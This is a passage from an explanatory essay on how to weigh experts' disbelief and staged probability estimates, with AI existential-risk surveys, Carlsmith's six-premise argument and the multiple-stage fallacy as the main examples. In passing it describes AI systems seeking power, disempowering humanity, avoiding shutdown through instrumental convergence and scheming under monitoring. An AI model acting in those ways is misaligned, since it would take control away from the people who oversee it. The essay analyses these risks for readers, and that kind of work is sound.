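Many real cases fall in between. The five may have read the same report and also looked for mistakes in it. Suppose each would endorse a reassuring report with probability 0.9 if the dam will stand and 0.7 if it will fail, because some readers would catch the error. Their combined ratio is 2 × (0.9 / 0.7)^5, or about 7.

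| Who doubts | Ratio against failure | Credence in failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 10% |
| One neighbour | 2 | 5.3% |
| Five who repeat one report | 2 | 5.3% |
| Five who checked the same report | 7 | 1.6% |
| Five independent neighbours | 32 | 0.35% |

To find out which row applies, she can ask each neighbour whether he would still doubt the danger if the report had said the opposite.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) provides an extreme case of dependence. Kauk asked 241 language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. If each answer were independent evidence with a ratio of 1.1, together they would change the odds by a factor of about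 nine billion. But developers train these models on overlapping text, including published polls of experts on this question, and 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. However, more expensive models gave higher figures, rising from 7.0 to 13.2 percent across the price range, and simple repetition of the training text does not obviously explain that rise.

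### When reasons replace authority

A doubter who gives his reasons lets the listener judge them. In his 2007 post *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a man called Arthur who hears two surprising claims about rocks, one from a famous geologist and one from a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Neither gives a reason, and Arthur sensibly believes the geologist and not the boy. He then hears two claims about physics, and believes the one with a detailed argument and references over the one whose argument skips steps.

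Yudkowsky then supplies the missing information. The geologist keeps at most a small advantage over the boy if their technical arguments are equally good and Arthur can follow them and check the references. If the two people who spoke about physics have equal credentials, the one with the better argument keeps nearly all of his advantage. Statisticians say that one piece of evidence screens off another when the second adds nothing once the first is known.

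Suppose, for example, that a consultant judges the upstream dam only from its drilling log. The log is clean with probability 0.8 if the dam will stand and 0.4 if it will fail. He calls the dam safe 90 percent of the time when the log is clean and, through carelessness, 10 percent of the time when it is bad. The resident again starts at 10 percent.

| What the resident knows | Credence in failure |
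|---|---|
| The consultant calls the dam safe | 5.9% |
| The log is clean | 5.3% |
| The log is clean and he calls the dam safe | 5.3% |
| The log is bad | 25% |
| The log is bad and he calls the dam safe | 25% |

Without the log, the consultant's opinion is worth having. With it, his opinion makes no difference, even when he contradicts it.

A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* objected that he could rearrange the words to argue equally well that authority screens off argument. That argument would be right, but for different cases. The log screens off the consultant's opinion because his opinion depends on the dam only through the log. If the consultant had instead formed his opinion from private knowledge of the dam and then written a report to fit, the report would depend on the dam only through his opinion, and anyone who already knew his opinion would learn nothing about the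 dam from the report.

The resident also has to be able to read the log. If she can't tell a good log from a bad one, the consultant's opinion may be the best evidence she has. Yudkowsky allows that some reliance on authority always remains, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the listener has never heard. So when an eminent scientist dismisses the risk of a catastrophe and the one reason he gives turns out to be bad, his disbelief loses much of its weight, but it keeps some if he probably has other reasons that he didn't mention.

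A similar problem arises with a person's own opinion. The resident reads the log herself and judges that the dam will probably stand. She now knows what the log contains and that a sensible person found it reassuring. If she counted both, she could lower her estimate twice because of one log. Some philosophers avoid this by counting only the judgement, on the principle that judgements screen evidence. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, finds this principle behind many views in contemporary epistemology and argues that it is false. It is at least awkward to apply. If her judgement screens off the log, then her judgement about that judgement should screen off the first one, and so on without end, and the log is never counted. It is simpler for her to count the log, and to treat the fact that she judged it reassuring as information about whether she reads logs well.

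### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. When peers disagree, neither has evidence the other lacks, so their disagreement shows that at least one of them has probably assessed the evidence badly.

David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who each work out in their heads what each person owes for a shared restaurant bill. One gets 43 dollars and the other 45. Christensen thinks that, until they check, each should become much less confident in their own answer and about equally confident in the two. His view does not require deferring to everything a peer says. If one friend had said that each share was 450 dollars, more than the whole bill, the other could reasonably conclude that he had made a mistake.

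Adam Elga defends the equal weight view, which holds that a person should estimate, before looking at the disputed reasoning, how likely she is to be right if she and someone else disagree. If the other person is her peer, the probability is one half, and she should keep that estimate once they disagree. Elga argues that the alternative is absurd, because someone who favoured her own side each time could go through a hundred disagreements without checking any answers and conclude from her own verdicts that she was the better judge.

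Thomas Kelly replies that this leaves out the evidence the two people started with. Suppose two residents work from the town's figures for the main dam. One gets the correct answer, 11.8 percent, while the other forgets the step about seepage and gets 21.6. If both move to the midpoint, they will settle on 16.7 percent, which the town's figures don't support. Kelly holds that what each should believe depends on all the evidence, which includes both the original figures and the fact that a peer read them differently. The resident who calculated correctly has better grounds for her answer than her neighbour has for his, even though their opinions, taken alone, count equally. Agreement doesn't make an answer reasonable either, since both residents could have forgotten the seepage and agreed on the wrong answer of 21.6 percent.

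Kelly is right about which answer the evidence supports, but the resident who has that answer can't yet tell that hers is correct. It is reasonable for her to lose some confidence until she finds the missing step, but after that she has no reason to stay at 16.7. A third person who can't do the sum has only the two opinions to go on, and he would find it hard to do better than giving them equal weight.

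Another problem for the equal weight view, which Weatherson raises in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, is that many competent philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it seems bound to become less confident in it. Elga replies that a rule for handling disagreement must exempt itself, because a rule that recommends abandoning itself gives inconsistent advice.

Averaging is also the wrong method when two people have different evidence. Suppose the resident starts at 10 percent and then hears from two experts who also started there. Each has found independent evidence and now says 2 percent. Their average is 2 percent, but their combined evidence supports about 0.4 percent, for the same reason that five independent doubters count for more than one. If both experts had relied on the same log, 2 percent would be right.

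Elga doubts that his view settles the disputes people care most about. Two people who disagree about abortion typically also disagree about many connected moral and factual questions, and each judges the other unreliable because of those disagreements. They do not regard each other as peers, so the rule for peers does not apply.

### Evidence of evidence

Another reason to take disbelief seriously is that a thoughtful doubter presumably has some evidence, even if he hasn't said what it is. Richard Feldman summed up the idea as "evidence of evidence is evidence". On this view, learning that somebody has evidence against a claim is itself evidence against it.

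Branden Fitelson showed that several exact versions of the slogan fail, at least if evidence for a claim means anything that makes it more probable. Suppose the owner of the upstream dam orders an emergency survey with probability 0.5 if the dam is going to fail and 0.1 if it isn't. A survey comes back clean with probability 0.1 if the dam is going to fail and 0.9 if it isn't. The resident's credence in failure starts at 10 percent. Learning that the owner has a clean survey would lower it to about 6 percent, so a clean survey would be evidence of safety. If she learns only that he has ordered a survey and received the result, the probability that he has a clean one rises from about 9 percent to 61 percent. But her credence in failure should also rise, to 36 percent, because owners mostly order emergency surveys when something looks wrong.

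Feldman's slogan is still a fair guide to ordinary cases, where the fact that a doubter has evidence doesn't come with bad news. In cases where the slogan might fail, we can get the right answer from the likelihood ratio of the news instead.

### What AI researchers say

The largest collection of expert opinion on catastrophe from AI comes from AI Impacts, a research group. In 2023 it emailed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 responded, or 15 percent. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

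AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median of the 1,489 answers had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18 percent. SMARTmania puts the overall response rate at about 10 percent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania discusses figures showing that a quarter of the respondents said 1 percent or less and another quarter said 25 percent or more. He takes this to show that the field can't agree on anything.

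*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave far higher answers to nearly the same question before the event began.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18% |
| Audience at Harvard | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Language models, November 2026 | 10% | 10.2% |

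The people at Harvard had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference. The question also differed slightly, offered ranges to choose from, and was asked more than two years after the 2023 survey.

Researchers' answers also depend on how a question is worded. Grace, who wrote the list of counterarguments, also leads the AI Impacts survey. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In another question, respondents divided 100 percent among five long-run effects of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a mean of 9 percent for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that framing affects the answers and says it keeps several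 versions of its questions for that reason.

A resident cannot treat 1,489 answers as 1,489 pieces of evidence, because researchers read the same papers and each other's opinions. Nor does the median tell her directly what to believe. It is useful to someone who can't assess the arguments and has no better way to choose a number. Someone who can assess them should count them once, and then ask whether researchers know anything that the arguments leave out. They do know how current systems work, but that is only part of what they would need to know to forecast extinction. (Superforecasters, selected for their record in forecasting, have given estimates roughly ten times lower than those of experts on the subject.)

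A low estimate of the risk may also depend on what the person expects governments to do. One reader who replied to Hanania pointed out that some optimists surely assume regulation will prevent the disaster. Their optimism would then be a poor argument against regulating.

### Why the experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied the beliefs behind these numbers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded, about 10 percent. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) instead of giving probabilities.

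| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Overall, 77 percent agreed with the last statement and 43 percent with the first, so some people must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a risk is exaggerated and that it deserves attention. People who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would work. Elga warned that when people disagree about connected questions like these, they stop regarding each other as peers.

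Field also found that many experts didn't know the literature they doubted. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Fifteen percent of people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

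If people doubt the risk because they don't know the arguments, then many doubters have never assessed those arguments, and their disbelief is weak evidence about whether the arguments are good. But there is little evidence for this explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23. Some of that correlation could come from the safety researchers, at most about ten people, who are both worried and well read. People who think a worry is silly also have little reason to read about it, so their doubt may have come before their unfamiliarity. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, their opinions hardly changed. That result doesn't support the explanation, though reading one short passage is no substitute for knowing the literature.

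People who work close to the technology also disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more about what is coming, or the companies may attract people who already expected explosive growth.

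### Who enters the field and who answers

People choose their work partly because of what they believe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students are worried about AI, and that a worried student has a 20 percent chance of going into AI safety while an unworried one has a 1 percent chance. The field then gets 20 worried recruits and 9 unworried ones, so 69 percent of it is worried before anyone has done any research. This majority would appear whether or not the danger was real. Conversely, someone who thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone may decline to help build it, which removes worried people from the companies and laboratories where surveys look for experts. Changes of mind after people enter a field are therefore better evidence than the average opinion within it, provided that people who change their minds and leave are still counted.

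Experts also choose whether to answer a survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already believe in the existential risk. A sceptic who thinks a subject is nonsense may refuse to spend an hour answering questions about it, just as he may never read its literature. But a worried researcher may also decline, perhaps because he thinks the matter is too serious for a questionnaire or has already answered too many.

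In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how large this bias could be, and considered whether worried people might have been three times as likely to answer. About 40 percent of respondents had given extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10 percent chance. With a bias that large, the true share among everyone invited would be about 18 percent. It would be about 67 percent if unworried people were three times as likely to answer instead. Even 18 percent would be a large minority, but we can't tell what most researchers think from the 15 percent who replied.

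A newer survey does not help much. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 9.7 percent expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity. That figure is the share of researchers who expect a very bad outcome, so it can't be compared with a median probability of 10 percent.

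Another commenter in the thread with Christiano proposed drawing perhaps 4,000 names at random and offering each person about $100. That might bring in more people like Dietterich, but it would not address the effect of the researchers' choice of profession, which they made years before anyone emailed them.

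## Checking an estimate built from a chain of steps

Some doubters give a number and show the steps that produced it. A listener can then check the steps instead of deciding how far to trust the person.

To make such an estimate, someone lists the steps that must happen for the catastrophe to occur, estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. The town did this when it multiplied 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 to get 0.10. Out of 1,000 dams that fit the town's figures, seepage has weakened 500, a severe flood hits 200 of those, and 100 of the flooded dams collapse. This method of counting works whether or not the events are connected, so the multiplication is valid. If the answer is wrong, either one of the figures is wrong or the list leaves out some way for the disaster to happen.

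It is easy to use the wrong figure for a step. Suppose a resident accepts the town's figures for seepage and the flood, but for the last step uses the chance that the foundation gives way at some point in the 20 years, whatever else happens. That chance can't be more than 0.118, the dam's total chance of failing, so he gets at most 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.118, or 2.4 percent, instead of the correct 10 percent. He should have used the chance that the foundation gives way once it is already weak and the flood has come.

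### Five stages to 2.6 percent

Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calculated his 2.6 percent estimate from five stages. Each stage is something that might prevent a catastrophe, and he estimated how likely each was to work if all the earlier ones had failed. The table shortens the wording of the stages that he and Harms agreed on. The last column gives a less hopeful reader's figures for comparison.

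| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance it works | Chance it fails | Chance it fails, less hopeful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds an AI that could seize power | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training makes such AIs safe | 70% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| People catch a dangerous AI in time and ban such systems | 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
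| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All five fail | | 2.6% | 12% |

None of the less hopeful reader's figures looks extreme, and each is within 0.2 of the blogger's, but her total is nearly five times his.

The blogger expected objections to his method and replied that the arithmetic is just as much a problem for pessimists. Someone who gives each of the five stages a 90 percent chance of going wrong gets only a 59 percent chance that all five do, and 80 percent each gives about a third. He accepted that people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough stages. But he didn't think he had done so, because at each stage he had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed.

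### Silver's six stages of doom

He had in mind the objection that Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", which means making an event look improbable by splitting it into steps and multiplying estimates that are too low. Yudkowsky's best-known example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the American statistician who edited the website FiveThirtyEight.

In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's idea, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes Silver's explanation that he got 2 percent by giving Trump a 50 percent chance at each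 stage, which multiplies out to about 1.6 percent.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. On Silver's figures, his chance of passing the last two should have been 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent.

Trump's victory doesn't by itself show that 2 percent was wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance do happen, and Arbital accepts that Silver may have been right to start low. The 25 percent is harder to defend, though comparing it with the betting in March is slightly unfair to Silver. His figures for the last two stages had to cover every way Trump might have reached them, including by a narrow margin, while bettors in March could see how he had actually reached them.

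Yudkowsky blames such errors on three habits. One is failing to update on the earlier steps. Silver knew that he needed conditional probabilities, but Arbital suggests that he still pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, instead of a Trump who had already won a string of contests and proved the experts wrong. It is hard to change one's mind as much for an imagined surprise as a real one would require.

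People also overlook other routes to an outcome, so some of the steps they list may not be necessary. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, so the sixth stage never took place.

The remaining habit is a preference for middling numbers. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.9 and someone splits it into ten steps. The steps need to average about 0.99 to give the right answer, so a person who thinks it immodest to go above 0.9 will get at most 0.35. The market's 75 percent for Trump implied about 80 percent for the delegates and 90 percent for the convention. Arbital points out that those two figures would have sounded overconfident without a market. A sceptic who wants a low final probability can also keep adding steps.

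*We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion, quotes Silver's later view that 2 or 5 percent had been too low and that 10 or 15 would have been "entirely appropriate". Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he also admitted having no statistical model behind his early forecasts. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model. So this famous failure of the method consisted of six round guesses, which gave an answer five to eight times too low by Silver's later standard.

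### Steps that share a cause

Conditional probabilities can be much higher than they look when the steps share a cause. Suppose a dam will fail only if its drains, alarm and gates all fail, and nearby residents think its owner is equally likely to neglect the equipment or maintain it. If he neglects it, each part independently has a 0.9 chance of failing. If he maintains it, that chance is 0.1. Each part therefore has a 0.5 chance of failing when considered on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. The chance that all three fail is actually about 36.5 percent, because neglect makes every part likely to fail.

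A neglectful owner's dam fails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and a careful owner's with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The right answer is the average of the two, 36.5 percent. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the same answer, because they take into account that each failure is evidence about the owner.

| Part | Chance of failing, considered alone | Chance of failing, given the failures above | Credence in neglect once it has failed |
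|---|---|---|---|
| Drains | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Alarm | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.988 |
| Gates | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| All three | 12.5% | 36.5% | |

Silver's stages had a common cause of this kind. Hot Air quotes him relying on the view that party leaders choose a nominee who is loyal and can win, and will go to extraordinary lengths to stop one who doesn't fit that description. Trump was in trouble at every late stage if that view was right and at none of them if it was wrong, and each stage he survived was evidence that it was wrong.

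Suppose Trump had an 80 percent chance of passing each stage if the party couldn't stop him and a 20 percent chance if it could, and that both cases were equally likely. His chance at each stage, considered alone, would still be 50 percent. But his chance of passing all six would be 13 percent, within the range Silver later called appropriate, and if he passed the first four, his chance of passing the last two would be 64 percent. The 80 and 20 percent figures are illustrative, not measured, and other pairs would give other totals. But they show that six stages can each have a 50 percent chance when considered alone, while the chance of passing all six is eight times Silver's estimate.

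The stages may also have affected one another directly. *Did data journalism lose*, a post on the same Princeton election site as Wang's, notes that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to favour him. Morris (2016) recalls that FiveThirtyEight had compared him with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, whose campaigns had collapsed in the previous cycle. That comparison was a reasonable way to judge his chances in August, but both of them had dropped out before New Hampshire voted, so it couldn't show how a candidate does after winning there.

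Dependence between the steps can also lower the risk. If the drains fail first and the fright makes the owner repair everything else, the chances that the alarm and the gates fail might drop from 0.5 to 0.2 each. The dam then fails with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 percent, rather than the 12.5 percent we get by multiplying 0.5 three times. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which kind of dependence to expect. An early disaster could show that people are bad at controlling AI systems, or it could frighten people into controlling them better.

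### Whether the blogger conditioned enough

Harms thinks the blogger made all three mistakes while saying he was avoiding them. Harms's best evidence comes from the third stage, where ordinary training has failed but better alignment methods might work. The blogger's reasons for hope at this stage include directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good behaviour, and training it in many environments. Those measures are much the same as the ones that have just failed.

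The blogger counts other reasons for hope twice as well. He says that researchers could read an AI's reasoning and notice it scheming. Harms replies that noticing the problem doesn't solve it. Noticing it might persuade people to shut the system down or impose a global ban, but the blogger already counts a shutdown in the fourth stage and a ban in the first.

Harms asks why the blogger separated the two alignment stages. Together they give a 91 percent chance that at least one method works, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. To check his figures, the blogger could set the stages aside and estimate directly how likely researchers are to solve alignment by any means. If he says 91 percent, his figures are at least consistent. If he says 75 percent, the total becomes 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 7.2 percent, and he probably didn't lower the odds of success enough when he imagined ordinary training failing.

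Harms later added a correction after a commenter pointed out that the blogger probably used "reinforcement learning from human feedback," the name of one training method, to mean all ordinary methods. Harms conceded that much of his attack on the second stage might then fail. However, the overlap with the third stage would get worse, because if all ordinary methods failed, that would rule out even more of what the blogger hoped for next.

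The complaint about alternative routes is weaker. Harms lists several routes that the five stages omit. People might use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, a single rogue system might do great harm even if most were safe, or humans might gradually lose control through competition. But the blogger meant his 2.6 percent to cover only misaligned AI and gave misuse a separate 8 percent, so quoting 2.6 percent as his estimate of the whole risk from AI leaves out the larger part.

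The blogger also wrote that "the outside view on each step" supports considerable uncertainty. Taking the outside view means judging from general experience and ignoring the details of the case. Harms uses the example of surviving superhuman AI for the next hundred years to show how this goes wrong. Someone who considers each year separately may feel that a 99 percent chance of survival is a modest estimate for a year she knows nothing about. Over a hundred years, those estimates multiply to a 37 percent chance of survival, which leaves a 63 percent chance of extinction. Splitting the question made disaster look likely this time because survival required every step to go well.

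His criticisms give good reason to think that 2.6 percent is too low, but they don't show by how much. Modest changes would be enough to double it, but reaching the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares would mean rejecting the blogger's figures at nearly every stage.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The most thorough estimate of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He estimates how likely it is that AI systems that people have lost control of will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divides the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before.

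Carlsmith gives a 65 percent chance that people will be able to build and afford AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks. He gives an 80 percent chance that there will be strong incentives to build them, and a 40 percent chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. He then gives a 65 percent chance that some of these systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage, a 40 percent chance that this will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered, and a 95 percent chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent.

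Carlsmith discusses the weaknesses of his method at length. He says that it may be hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises, and that people's reluctance to give high probabilities may drive the total down as premises are added. He also treats the product as a minimum because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe. For example, a laboratory might build such a system out of curiosity even if nobody had much incentive to, or release a dangerous one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for routes like these.

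To see whether the number of premises mattered, he restated the argument with three. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent, almost the same as before. This is some evidence that the number of steps had little effect on his answer. But he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of six premises, and he says himself that the exercise does little to remove the bias.

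He acknowledges that the number is unstable. When he put in his lowest and highest plausible figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising his probabilities for the first five premises to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent would be enough to produce a change of that size, without a dramatic change of mind about any one of them.

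Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and Soares replied with *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021). He called the report clear and well-reasoned and agreed that the risk is serious, but he objected to how it divides up the risk. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he thought that survival needs many things to go right, so the chain of steps should describe survival rather than catastrophe (see the next section). He used three premises, gave them probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, and put the overall risk above 77 percent.

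Soares's estimate is far higher than Carlsmith's, but using fewer premises explains little of the difference. Carlsmith still got under 5 percent when he used three premises himself. They mainly disagree about how hard alignment is and how competently people will respond to trouble, and they would still disagree about both however they divided up the question.

Twelve reviewers published an overall estimate. The highest was Soares's, the lowest was 0.00002 percent, and the middle two were 2 and 3.5 percent. In 2023 the company Good Judgment also asked 21 superforecasters to assess the premises. The table compares the superforecasters' combined estimates and Carlsmith's with those of two reviewers, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the philosopher David Thorstad.

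| Premise, given the ones above | Carlsmith | Lifland | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford such AI by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Power-seeking does a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 80% | 0.5% | 5% |
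| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 30% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The steps make it easy to see where people disagree. Thorstad is more confident than Carlsmith that the technology will arrive. His overall estimate is so low mainly because he thinks it very unlikely that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, or that AI will disempower humanity even if it does great damage. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their figures imply about a 10 percent chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but they gave humanity a 95 percent chance of recovering from it.

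They also gave the last premise only a 40 percent probability, though Carlsmith regards it as a question of ethics more than forecasting. A reader who has already decided that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe should replace their 40 percent with her own figure and keep their other estimates.

The superforecasters' probabilities for the premises multiply to about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the 1 percent they gave overall. This can happen even if none of them multiplied wrongly, because each figure in the column is a median, and the product of several medians needn't equal the median of the products. In answer to another question, they gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together those make 2.4 percent, which is harder to compare because it covers a longer period and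 a differently defined danger.

Combining other people's estimates can introduce an error that none of them made. Suppose a reader gives Lifland and Thorstad each an even chance of being right. She should average their totals, which gives 15 percent. If she instead averages their figures for each premise and then multiplies those averages, she gets 3.4 percent, which is too low. If the early premises come true, she should trust Lifland more because he expected them, and he also expects the later ones.

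The same reasoning applies to someone who has only her own opinion and knows that others disagree. Reviewers who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think that AI would disempower humanity once things went wrong. If a sceptic imagines that alignment is hard, she is imagining that the people she disagrees with were right about something important. She should then give more weight to their views on the next step, even if she can't see why they hold them.

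### Judging the whole story at once

People also do badly when they judge the probability of a catastrophe as a whole instead of step by step. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published experiments in which people chose between bets. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was nine-tenths red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, even though the probability of winning was 0.9^7, or 0.48, against 0.50 for the single draw. They probably started from the 0.9 and didn't adjust down far enough.

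Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a larger error in 1982, when they questioned professional forecasters at a conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this break would follow. The second chance can't be higher, since the break has to happen in both cases. But the forecasters asked about Poland gave an average estimate more than three times as high, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

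In experiments reported in 2013, Håkan Nilsson, Jörg Rieskamp and Mirjam Jenny found that reminding people of the probabilities of separate events reduced their overestimates of how often the events would happen together. More experience of the separate events did not stop people from overestimating. Most participants seemed to be taking a kind of average of the probabilities when they should have multiplied them.

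The blogger cites the conjunction fallacy in his own defence, and these experiments do support writing the steps down. Readers are likely to overestimate the probability of a vivid account of AI takeover in which each event leads naturally to the next. But Bar-Hillel told people the proportion of red marbles, and the draws were independent, so their mistake was in combining correct figures. The multiple-stage fallacy is a mistake in the figures themselves, so multiplying more carefully doesn't prevent it. Arbital warns that people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may be especially easy to persuade with a long list of stages.

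Multiplying the probabilities of the steps and estimating the final probability directly tend to go wrong in different ways, so it makes sense to do both. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether the product of the probabilities they gave the premises differed from the probability they would have given directly. If a person's two answers are far apart, at least one is wrong, and looking for the reason may uncover a route to catastrophe that the steps leave out or a step she hasn't thought through. Averaging the two answers without looking for the reason would miss such problems.

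### Whether "fallacy" is the right word

Yudkowsky thinks people should give up the method. Arbital quotes him as saying that he has never used it, and that if even Silver couldn't make it work, "we just shouldn't try."

Jeff Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had used stages to estimate the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that a company would freeze his body after he died and someone would later revive him. Yudkowsky called his estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy.

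Kaufman answers each charge. He had made every estimate conditional on the earlier steps, and had explained this in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed first. He agrees that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps properly, but describes how he tried. He reasoned that if technology had advanced far enough to scan a frozen brain, computers would probably be cheap, so the simulation was unlikely to be too expensive to run. He knew of no other route to revival that would add much to the chance of success. He admits that his first version had too many categories labelled "other", which together gave a 75 percent chance of failure, and says he corrected this. He also says he wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

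Deciding the threshold in advance is a good precaution because it makes it harder to add stages until the estimate gives the desired answer. It doesn't show that his estimate was accurate, and it will be a long time before the estimate can be tested against the results of cryonics.

Kaufman's other evidence is that businesses regularly use the method successfully. A company that wants to know how many visitors to its website will buy something estimates the fraction who go from each page to the next and multiplies the fractions. He says this does much better than guessing the final rate. But the company can count thousands of visitors at each page, and those visitors have passed all the earlier pages, so each fraction is already conditional on the earlier steps. Nobody can count worlds in which alignment failed and see how many recovered. The example supports multiplying, but it gives little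 reason to trust the guesses that go into a forecast of catastrophe.

Neither side has much evidence about how accurate staged forecasts are in general. Yudkowsky cites Silver's failed estimate and Kaufman's unresolved one. A proper test would use many events whose outcomes are now known, and compare forecasts from people who used stages with forecasts from people who judged each event as a whole. Until someone runs that test, a reader has no basis for correcting every product of six guesses by multiplying it by five or any other fixed number.

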